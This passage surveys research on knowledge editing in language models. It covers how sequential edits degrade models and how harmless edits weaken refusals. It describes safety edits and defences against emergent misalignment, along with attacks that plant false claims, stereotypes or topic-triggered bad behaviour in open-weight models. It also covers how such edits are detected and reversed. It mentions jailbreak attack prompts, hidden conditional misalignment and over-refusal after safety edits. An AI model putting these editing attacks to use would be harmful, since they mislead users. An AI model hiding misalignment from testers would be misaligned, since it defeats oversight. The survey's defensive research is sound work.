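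Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look for damage very close to the edit. They add random noise to the input vectors of an edited prompt and compare the model's final activations before and after editing. For AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, the similarity was 67.7 out of 100, even though edit success was 99.6%. It is hard to say how much of this change is damage, because a slightly altered version of the edited prompt should often produce the new answer, and the noisy vectors needn't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

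### Edit success under realistic conditions

Lenient scoring also inflates edit success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used edits to correct the ones a model had got wrong. Six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7B-chat's mistakes, whereas earlier papers reported success rates of about 96%.

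The usual test supplies the right tokens, cuts the output to the length of the right answer, and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic test, the model gets an instruction before the question and generates text until it stops by itself, and another model judges the whole answer. The table shows how much the choice of test matters for single edits to Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
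|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56% |
| WISE | 91% | 12% |
| GRACE | 100% | 2% |

The new questions were somewhat harder, but that explains little of the drop. On CounterFact, the average over methods and models also fell, from 97% to 56%. GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in added memory modules, did worst. They had stored the fact, but they failed mainly because the model gave the right answer and then went on to write something false, so a user would still receive a bad answer.

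Yang, Sun and colleagues found that single edits did little harm to unrelated answers, but series of edits were much worse. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate under realistic testing was only about 10%.

### Many edits in sequence

Earlier work on PRUNE, including a test with redefined concepts, linked this decline to the way edits distort a weight matrix. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions that the original matrix stretches most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the loss of ability closely follows the disruption.

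Standard editing scores can look normal even when a model's general knowledge has collapsed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with several methods. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 63% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MEMIT and an aggressive form of fine-tuning did the same to Mistral-7B. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

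These collapses depend on the set-up. MEMIT left Qwen at 60.5%, and Suresh and Hariharan had found AlphaEdit stable for 3,000 edits on Llama-3. Anand estimated the keys of old knowledge from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened the protection AlphaEdit and MEMIT provide.

A model can also keep its MMLU score and still answer other questions less accurately. A gentler form of fine-tuning left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged. Anand then asked the model about facts that no edit had touched and supplied three documents: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The unedited model answered 59% of the questions correctly, the fine-tuned one 47% and the one edited with MEMIT 45%.

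To see what had changed, Anand measured how strongly a document $c$ pulls the model from its remembered answer to a competing one:

$$M = \log P(\text{competing answer} \mid q, c) - \log P(\text{remembered answer} \mid q, c)$$

A model that judges evidence well should have values of $M$ far from zero mainly when its choice is right. After the edits, values far from zero were a less reliable sign of a correct choice. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no such effect, so the editing caused this, not just the size of the change. The gentle fine-tuning had also tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so an unchanged MMLU score didn't mean the model was otherwise intact. Real searches also rarely return a misleading document every time.

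### How well the remedies work

Methods from 2025 and 2026 can make far longer series of edits without this collapse. Several of them share the rescaling step that Ma, Chen and colleagues identified. For the signal $v$ behind an edit, with running mean $m$ and running standard deviation $\sigma$, this step computes

$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the shift that all the edits share, which would otherwise build up. Successive weight changes are then nearly perpendicular to each other and stay limited in size. The estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$ improve as edits accumulate, so early edits help later ones. The team's method, StableEdit, therefore starts with practice edits. It kept Llama-3-8B close to its original scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits.

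Other remedies work differently:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues protect the most-stretched directions of the weight matrix, which substantially preserved general abilities in runs of up to 20,000 edits.
- *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only stored vectors for short word sequences and avoids large changes to the ones that the model often reuses. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its ability to recognize paraphrases fell more.
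- *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores comparable to the unedited model's on most general tasks after 10,000 edits.
- *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) makes its edits simultaneously and kept nearly all of the model's general ability with 10,000 of them. Thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit caused substantial losses.

A remedy that works for short facts may fail on longer texts. Xu and colleagues found that MOSE, which rotates the weight matrix, preserved general abilities during a long series of CounterFact edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5-7B with edits written as free text. It had done substantial damage by 200 edits, and after 500 the model scored near zero on three general tasks. With AnyEdit and RECT, scores fell that low after only 100 edits. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing should get about half right. The models had presumably stopped giving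 usable answers. *ManiEdit*'s own method kept scores near their original level for all 500 edits. Definitions are usually longer than the names and places in CounterFact, so results on short facts may understate the damage from concept edits.

Most of these studies test general ability with short classification tasks, which wouldn't detect the poorer judgement of evidence that Anand measured. Their locality scores warrant the same caution as the older ones. After 20,000 ZsRE edits with StableEdit, Llama-3-8B scored 48% on locality, higher than the unedited model's 39%.

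### Harmless edits and safety training

Value leakage changes how a model behaves when someone edits its values, but ordinary fact edits can also affect its behavior. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made harmless CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked it malicious questions and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. Before any edits, 12.3% of the answers were unsafe. NSE is a method that edits selected neurons, and SAME is the team's remedy.

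| Harmless edits | MEMIT | NSE | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 1,500 | 12.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| 2,500 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 12.6% |

AlphaEdit raised the rate of unsafe answers by nine points after 2,000 edits, while MEMIT and NSE had little effect until 2,500. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's last figure dropped because the model's general ability had declined. A model that can no longer write a useful answer will also give fewer harmful ones, so the drop may not be an improvement. Safety evaluations therefore need to test general ability too.

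Harmless edits probably weaken refusals because keys overlap, though the experiment doesn't establish this. AlphaEdit protects the keys of Wikipedia facts but not those of requests that the model should refuse, so edits can disturb the unprotected keys.

SAME addresses this in two ways. It adds keys from malicious questions that the model refuses to the set that the edit must protect. It also pushes each edit towards refusal. To find the right direction, the team placed one of two instructions before each malicious question, either demanding an answer or telling the model to refuse anything harmful. They then fitted a linear map $T$ that turns the activations from the first case into those from the second. For an activation $h$, the safety direction is

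$$d(h) = \frac{T(h) - h}{\lVert T(h) - h \rVert}$$

When SAME searches for the activation change $\Delta h$ that will produce the new answer, it maximizes

$$\log P(\text{new answer}) + \alpha\,\Delta h \cdot d(h)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to safety. If several changes would produce the new answer, this favours the one closest to the safety direction. SAME applies a similar term when it updates the weights.

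On Llama, SAME kept the rate of unsafe answers within about half a percentage point of the original, with 99.5% edit success after 2,500 edits. Its locality score was 67%, better than AlphaEdit's 62% but worse than MEMIT's 74%.

The pattern was similar on Qwen3-4B, where 9.7% of answers were unsafe before editing. AlphaEdit raised this to 15.6% after 3,000 edits, and the model broke down at 3,500. With SAME, the rate instead fell to 5.8% after 3,500 edits. The drop could be a real gain in safety, but the model may also have started refusing harmless requests, which the team's safety tests don't measure.

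## Using concept edits to make models safer

Harmless edits can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Researchers also edit models for the opposite purpose, to stop them from giving harmful answers or from picking up bad habits during training. An edit of this kind has to meet four conditions before anyone can rely on it as a safety measure:

- It reaches the whole concept, including harmful requests in other words, in other languages or in disguise.
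- It stays within the concept, so that the model still answers harmless questions and keeps its general ability.
- It lasts through later edits and further training.
- A tester can check it, which means telling a safer model apart from a broken one or from one that has only learned a habit of answering.

The edits in earlier sections all have limits. Erased hazardous knowledge often returns, NeVA also changes values it wasn't meant to change, and the tests of Behavior Editing can't rule out that the model only learned a habit of answering. Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents are more robust but require far more material.

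### Detoxifying a model with one example

Detoxification means stopping a model from producing harmful answers. ROME is a poor fit for this because it needs a subject whose key it can edit, and a harmful request may run to several sentences without a clear subject. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a benchmark, SafeEdit, and an editing method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring).

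SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories, such as where to sell stolen art, with 48 attack prompts. An attack prompt is text placed around a question to get past a model's refusals, for example by offering a tip. Each entry also has a safe and an unsafe answer. DINM needs only one entry to edit a model:

1. It gives the model the safe and the unsafe answer and compares the activations $h$ in every layer. The layer where they differ most is the "toxic layer", $\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{safe}} - h_{\ell}^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert$.
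2. It freezes the whole model except the second weight matrix of that layer's MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.
3. It trains this matrix for a few steps to make the safe answer more likely, while keeping the model's predictions on a harmless question close to the original ones.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -c\,\log P_{\text{new}}(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{attack}) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid \text{harmless question})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid \text{harmless question})\bigr)$$

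where $c$ sets the weight given to safety. DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every user's message, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The table shows how often the model answered safely when both the question and the attack prompt differed from those used for the edit.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning of one layer | MEND | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 39% | 31% | 78% |
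| Mistral-7B | 49% | 52% | 56% | 94% |

A large part of this gain comes from the added sentence. The sentence alone raised safe answers to 55% on LLaMA and 75% on Mistral, while the edit alone raised them to 52% and 61%. Against the attack used for the edit, however, the edit alone did better, succeeding at least 98% of the time, compared with about 60% for the sentence alone.

Editing a random layer instead of the one DINM identified as toxic lowered the average over five safety tests from 97% to 68% on Mistral and from 89% to 80% on LLaMA. DINM's way of choosing a layer is evidently better than chance, but that doesn't show that harmful behaviour is stored there. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that DINM partly erases the toxic region, while ordinary safety training only routes information around it. A probe detected 2.7% less toxicity in the edited weights and no change in the information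 flowing into them. That information could not have changed, because DINM edits nothing before those weights, and 2.7% is a small reduction to account for such a large change in behaviour.

The edit also affected responses to harmless requests. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models tended to respond with an apology and a disclaimer that they had no opinions. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51% to 48% for Mistral and from 55% to 53% for LLaMA, and edited models sometimes produced repetitive text.

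### Safe answers that are only broken ones

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the repetition was a serious problem when they applied DINM to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Strong edits largely eliminated unsafe answers, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B then produced almost nothing except repeated text, such as "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels this text safe because it contains nothing harmful, an effect Dong and colleagues call pseudo-detoxification. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers, and only Qwen2-7B became safe without noticeable repetition.

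SafeEdit's original scores come from such a classifier, so some of the responses counted in DINM's 94% on Mistral may be broken text. The drop in Mistral's fluency score, from 5.3 to 4.6, also suggests this.

Dong and colleagues then counted repetition as a failure, tuned the settings for each model, and edited each model against ten attacks, one after another. Failures fell steadily only on Llama-2-7B. Three models increasingly repeated themselves, and on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and made the model less safe. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after eight edits. The test used a single random order, but a method that can't handle ten edits in one order is not ready for the number of attacks a public chatbot would face.

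Edits made in English mostly failed to protect a model in the eight other languages tested, again with Qwen2-7B as the main exception. Editing separately in each language didn't solve this, because on most models DINM was much less effective in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Hindi. DINM therefore protects against new attacks in English, but its effect doesn't last through further edits, and on most of these models it doesn't extend to the same concept in other languages.

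### Why harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate

Another way to make a model refuse is to train a small addition that alters its activations. LoFiT adds a learned vector to the output of each attention component. ReFT rewrites the activation vector $h$ along a few directions:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ picks out the directions, and $W$ and $b$ set the new values along them. These methods work well on plain harmful requests but badly on disguised ones. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that after LoFiT was trained on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary refusals, only 2.5% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with 45% of disguised ones.

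They blame entanglement, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a model represents a request with two numbers.

| Request | Help (1) or prevent (−1) | Theft (1) or rescue (−1) | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a theft | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Prevent a theft | −1 | 1 | No |
| Help with a rescue | 1 | −1 | No |
| Prevent a rescue | −1 | −1 | Yes |

The harmful requests average $(0, 0)$, and so do the harmless ones. Subtracting the averages, the usual recipe for a concept direction, gives zero, so there is no direction to remove. Earlier work had proved that a linear edit $h \rightarrow Ph + b$ removes every linear trace of a concept $z$ exactly when

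$$P\,\text{Cov}(h, z) = 0$$

In the example, this covariance is zero before any edit, but the two numbers together still identify the harmful requests. Deleting the first number would hide which requests are harmful, but it would also remove the model's information about whether it was being asked to help or to prevent.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, states a theorem that the least damaging way to hide an entangled concept completely is to replace every activation with the same constant, which destroys all information. The example shows that this is too strong, because deleting one number hides harmfulness completely and changes the activations half as much as a constant would, measured by squared distance. The example does support the weaker claim in the summary of the published version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, that entanglement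 makes unsafe behaviour difficult to erase without harming general ability.

### COCA: naming the concept first

COCA (Concept Concentration) changes the training examples instead of looking for a better direction. GPT-4o rewrites the standard refusal to each harmful request. The new response reasons about the request, lists the concepts involved (such as "evading law enforcement"), states which are unsafe, and then refuses. In the table above, this would be like adding a column with the product of the two numbers, which separates harmful from harmless requests by itself. An intervention such as LoFiT or ReFT is then trained on these examples.

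Yang and colleagues tested the result with six ways of disguising requests, such as role play, ciphers and computer code. Ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics and coding. All figures come from the first version of the paper.

| Intervention | Training examples | Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Ability, Llama-3.1-8B | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | Ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
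| LoFiT | SRG, another set with safety reasoning | 17.1% | | 18.6% |
| LoFiT | COCA | 10.4% | 44.3% | 16.9% |
| ReFT | Ordinary refusals | 44.3% | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| ReFT | COCA | 22.4% | 43.5% | 20.6% |
| ACE | None | 9.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% |

ACE, which edits concepts without training, blocked the most attacks but ruined the model's general ability. COCA kept general ability intact and, on Qwen, reduced the share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused from 32.8% to 21.2%.

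Most of the improvement doesn't depend on COCA's particular format, since LoFiT did nearly as well with the other reasoning examples, especially on Qwen. Reasoning about a request before answering may matter more than concentrating the concept. Naming the specific concept does seem to help, though, since attacks on Llama succeeded 3.5 to 36 points more often when parts of the reasoning were replaced with fixed, generic text.

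The evidence that COCA untangles concepts inside the model is a two-dimensional plot of one layer's activations, where harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart after training. The plot leaves out most of the dimensions. Testers can also inspect COCA's written reasoning, but it isn't always accurate. In one printed example, a user asks how to terrorize someone by text message, and the model is right to refuse but names the wrong concept, saying the request is for a ransom letter.

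On Llama, COCA also failed to block 36% of requests hidden in code. LoFiT and ReFT are small additions to a model, so anyone with the weights can leave them out.

### Removing a concept while a model learns

DINM and COCA repair a model's response to harmful requests. A third use of concept edits is to keep a model from learning something unwanted in the first place, such as the broad bad behaviour of emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such unintended generalization. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe it as removing a concept's representation during training. If $v$ is the concept's direction, with length one, removing it replaces each activation $h$ with

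$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The rest of the model then receives the same input no matter how much of the concept is in $h$. Training can't lower the loss by adding more of the concept at that point, so the model has to fit the data some other way. In the persona experiment described earlier, the same kind of removal prevented broad misalignment.

A close relative, BLOCK-EM, penalizes the growth of a concept instead of removing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first let a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct become misaligned by training it to give bad financial advice. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that had changed, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. They then trained the original model again with an extra loss. For features that misalignment strengthens, the loss is

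$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_k \text{ReLU}\bigl(z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. The penalty is zero unless a feature rises above its original level. A mirror-image term covers features that misalignment weakens.

The same 20 features worked for training on bad advice in other fields, such as health and law. Across six fields, BLOCK-EM cut broad misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow task, with a relative loss of 4%. Training on bad advice is a demanding test because the method has to block bad behaviour everywhere except in the trained field.

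Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could also produce misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept the misalignment rate lower. The concept evidently extended beyond the original 20 features, so blocking only those didn't have a lasting effect.

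### Refusal training and data filtering

Developers usually make models safe by training them on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse ones. Wang and colleagues compared DINM with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the examples, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the pairs. Safe answers are again responses to new questions with new attack prompts, but the test set differs from the earlier one.

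| Method | Safe answers, LLaMA-2 | Trivia, LLaMA-2 | Safe answers, Mistral | Trivia, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| SFT | 71% | 55% | 82% | 10% |
| DPO | 77% | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| DINM | 87% | 52% | 94% | 43% |

DINM looks better here, particularly on Mistral, where both kinds of training severely lowered the model's trivia score. But its figures include the effect of the added sentence and perhaps some repetition, and a small academic training run is a poor substitute for a developer's own safety training. COCA allows a fairer comparison, since Meta publishes its own safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time on Meta's version and 10.4% of the time on LoFiT with COCA. The 14.8% is the average of the six separate results, though the paper reports an average of 17.7%. LoFiT with COCA's lead comes entirely from two attacks,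 mainly the one that uses code, and Meta's version did slightly better on three others.

Safety training can also make a model less safe. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci, a widely used collection of preference pairs, contains examples that reward a model for complying with unsafe requests. A Llama model trained on these pairs scored lower on safety than before.

Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it can prevent a model from acquiring hazardous information at all, and it substantially increases the amount of fine-tuning needed to put that information back. That is an advantage over erasure, but filtering can't fix an existing model without retraining it.

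It also works less well for habits than for facts. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training examples, then tried to stop the model from learning them. Deleting the individual tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits than steering, a changed prompt or a changed reward, because such traits don't depend on particular words. The changed reward is simply

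$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. For formatting habits, such as too much bold text, deleting tokens was among the best methods.

### Ordinary examples against a concept direction

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a concept edit is needed to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields. One defence, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the direction is already present, training pushes the weights less towards it. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is evil.

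A simpler defence mixes ordinary harmless examples into the training data, adding 5% in this case. The improved version selects examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. The table shows the results averaged over the four fields.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Harmful answers in the trained field |
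|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column shows whether the model still learned its narrow task. Steering prevented slightly more misalignment than the selected examples and kept the model more coherent, but it interfered with learning. The interference was worse in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems normally rose from 66% to 91%, but it fell to 38% with steering at the strength used in the table. Mixing in harmless examples did not harm its performance.

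Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected examples are currently the best defence. BLOCK-EM might challenge that conclusion. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own tests, it balanced safety and learning better than preventive steering, inoculation prompting and the penalty, but they didn't compare it with selected examples.

Ease of use matters too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) notes that inoculation prompting requires only a changed prompt, whereas ablation and steering require access to the model's activations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers already use inoculation prompting in frontier models. By contrast, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes preventive steering and the penalty as uncommon when training production models.

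The same paper found that a model can pass the usual tests after inoculation and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Including written reasoning in the training examples reduced this hidden misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Concept edits made during training therefore need testing with prompts that resemble the training data as well as neutral ones.

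## Edits made to cause harm, and how they are detected and undone

Methods for making a model safer can also make it harmful. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this risk has received too little attention. The harmful uses they list include spreading false information, adding bias and weakening a model's refusals. These uses come from research demonstrations, not from known attacks on the public.

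### Who could do it, and to whom

The paper describes an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, edits it and uploads it again to a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share models. The attacker might claim that the edited model summarizes news better than the original, and this might be true. When the paper appeared in early 2025, such sites did not check whether a model resulted only from the training its publisher described. Someone who downloads the model gets billions of numbers and an unverified description of what they do.

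The team rated each group's exposure by judgement, not measurement. The most exposed people never run the model themselves but read its text in articles or on social media, often without knowing that a model wrote it. People who run open models directly, such as journalists who want to keep their material private, are the next most exposed. The team considers companies that build or fine-tune models much less vulnerable, unless an employee makes the edit.

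Editing takes few resources and usually needs only one example per fact, whereas the team estimates that fine-tuning with an adapter needs hundreds. Many more people could therefore edit a model than could retrain one. Unchanged benchmark scores also matter because many users rely on them when choosing a model.

The threat from malicious edits is limited because most people use proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't edit, although an employee with access still could. One objection to worrying about such edits is that unedited models already make false and biased statements. Youssef and colleagues reply that an edit can target a single claim, so tests designed to find systematic patterns may miss it.

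### False claims and bias

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted harmful statements into five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were false claims about everyday subjects, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others used specialist terms, such as "osteoblasts", the cells that build bone. The table averages the published results over the five models. "Other name" means the question used a different word for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines.

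| Method | Everyday claim, original question | Everyday claim, other name | Specialist claim, original question | Specialist claim, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 50% | 65% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 60% | 49% | 51% | 32% |
| In-context editing | 92% | 85% | 89% | 53% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are easier to insert. The difference is small on the original question and much larger when the question uses another name. ROME's success on everyday claims ranged from 45% on Alpaca-7B to 90% on Llama-3-8B. In-context editing did best, but it requires control of the prompt, so it doesn't carry over to a model others download.

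The team also inserted single stereotyped sentences, for instance that whoever does badly in a maths class is female. On Llama-3-8B, ROME raised the share of answers that matched the inserted stereotypes from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. Judging from these percentages, the samples probably contained only 25 sentences for gender and 27 for race.

They then measured whether inserting one such sentence made the model less fair in general. They used BBQ, a test that includes questions without enough information for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". For each kind of bias, they inserted five sentences, one at a time, and averaged the results. A single gender edit with ROME also made Llama-3-8B more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation. In-context edits had much less of this effect.

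Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but their score counts any answer other than "unknown" as biased. The edit replaces "unknown" with an answer such as "female", so it may mainly have trained the model not to answer "unknown". A model that guesses people's abilities from their sex or race would still do harm. Counting how often the model chose the stereotyped person over the other would show whether the edit also made it favor stereotypes more.

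A single harmful edit barely changed Llama-3-8B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 62.4% before editing, 61.1% to 62.0% after harmful edits, and 59.9% to 62.0% after edits that corrected mistakes, so nobody could tell a harmful edit from a useful one from these scores. But none of the four tests measures bias, and the team's results indicate that a bias test would have raised suspicion. A false claim about vaccines is harder to find, because somebody has to ask the model about vaccines.

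Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept-ROT* that an edit can tie bad behaviour to a whole topic, such as computer science, and not just to one word.

### Detecting an edited fact

Li, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* that a change is trivial to detect by comparing the model's weights with the originals, if those are available and nobody has fine-tuned the model. This works less well for the supposed news summarizer, because legitimate fine-tuning would also have changed many of its weights. Other methods check the model's behavior for signs of editing.

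*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to tell whether an individual fact has been edited. The tester asks the edited model about the fact and records both the final layer's activations at the last token of the question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The classifier learns from 126 facts, half of them edited. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of edited facts it finds with the share of facts it flags that were in fact edited. MALMEN is a method related to MEND that makes many edits at once.

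| Editing method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| ROME | 98% | 91% | 97% | 93% |
| MEMIT | 89% | 78% | 74% | 75% |
| MEND | 81% | 59% | 73% | 54% |
| MALMEN | 76% | 62% | 70% | 68% |

ROME edits are easy to detect because the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the inserted answers. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of 4.5% to its original answers and 87% to answers inserted with ROME. MALMEN edits change the probabilities much less.

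A classifier trained on an edited base model worked about as well on edited versions of the same model that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A tester can therefore train the classifier on their own edits to the public base model, then use it to examine somebody else's version. Testing on a different set of facts lowered the scores somewhat for ROME and MEMIT edits, and to as low as 7% for MALMEN edits. The tests included only successful edits, and the tester knew which editing method had been used.

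A more basic difficulty is that the tester needs a list of facts to check. It appears that about half the test facts were edited, whereas almost none would be in a real model. For ROME on GPT-J, the best published figures correspond to finding 97% of edits and wrongly flagging about 1.4% of unedited facts. If somebody checked 100,000 facts, of which 100 were edited, the classifier would find 97 of the edits and raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

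### Identifying the kind of edit

A detected edit may be harmless, such as a correction to an outdated fact. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to sort a model's answers into six classes: unedited answers, ordinary fact updates, and four kinds of harmful edits (false information, offensive content, biased statements and bad advice about how to behave).

The researchers used 1,432 questions, four models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and three editing methods that don't need a subject and an object. Eight classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.745, and even the best result had an error rate of 13.8%. Fact updates were the easiest class to recognize, and unedited answers were the hardest because the classifiers often mistook them for edits. Classifiers trained on one editing method and tested on another kept more than 60% of their performance in 111 of 144 comparisons.

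The classifiers may be recognizing the subject of a question more than the traces of an edit. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, while the best one using the model's activations scored between 0.77 and 0.85. A question about the role of women is likely to belong to the bias class whether or not anyone has edited the model. The classifiers also did about as well when the edits had often failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to traces left by failed edits, but a classifier that relied on the subject would also do about as well in those cases.

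### Tracing an edit from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EditScope, a tracing method that recovers the inserted answer from the edited weight matrix. The method doesn't need a list of suspected facts, the original matrix or the question used for the edit.

They first make 600 practice edits and keep the edited matrix from each. They then put these matrices into the model one at a time, give it the same five meaningless tokens each time, and train an unedited part of the model to write the answer that the edit inserted. Because the input never changes, the model has to get the answer from the matrix. When the trained model receives an edited matrix it has not seen before, it writes the answer that edit inserted.

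This works because ROME makes the new answer so prominent that it can appear without the subject. Tracing finds only the answer, so it might return "Paris" without revealing that the edit was about the Space Needle. A second classifier predicted the relation, such as a location or a profession, from 30 possibilities. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama-3-8B, compared with about 3% for guessing.

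### Reversing an edit from the weights

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits without any training. One can write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix of its own, and if that addition is large, it should dominate the first few terms. The method deletes the $k$ strongest terms and keeps the rest:

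$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{reversed}} = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of a term, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. A small example shows why this removes an edit more reliably than it restores the old answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{edit}} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{reversal}} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

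The key $(0, 1)$ originally produced $(0, 1)$, and the edit changed the output to $(0, 10)$. Deleting the strongest term removes the edit but also the original 1. In a real model, other terms and layers can often supply what is missing.

The table gives results for single CounterFact edits. A reversal counts as successful if the model's next token is the same as before the edit. The tracing figures are for relations absent from the practice edits.

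| Edit | Inserted answer traced | Original answer restored | Terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.7% | 95% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 94% | 80% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 91% | 80% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 63% | 13 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 55% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 61% | 75% | 54 |
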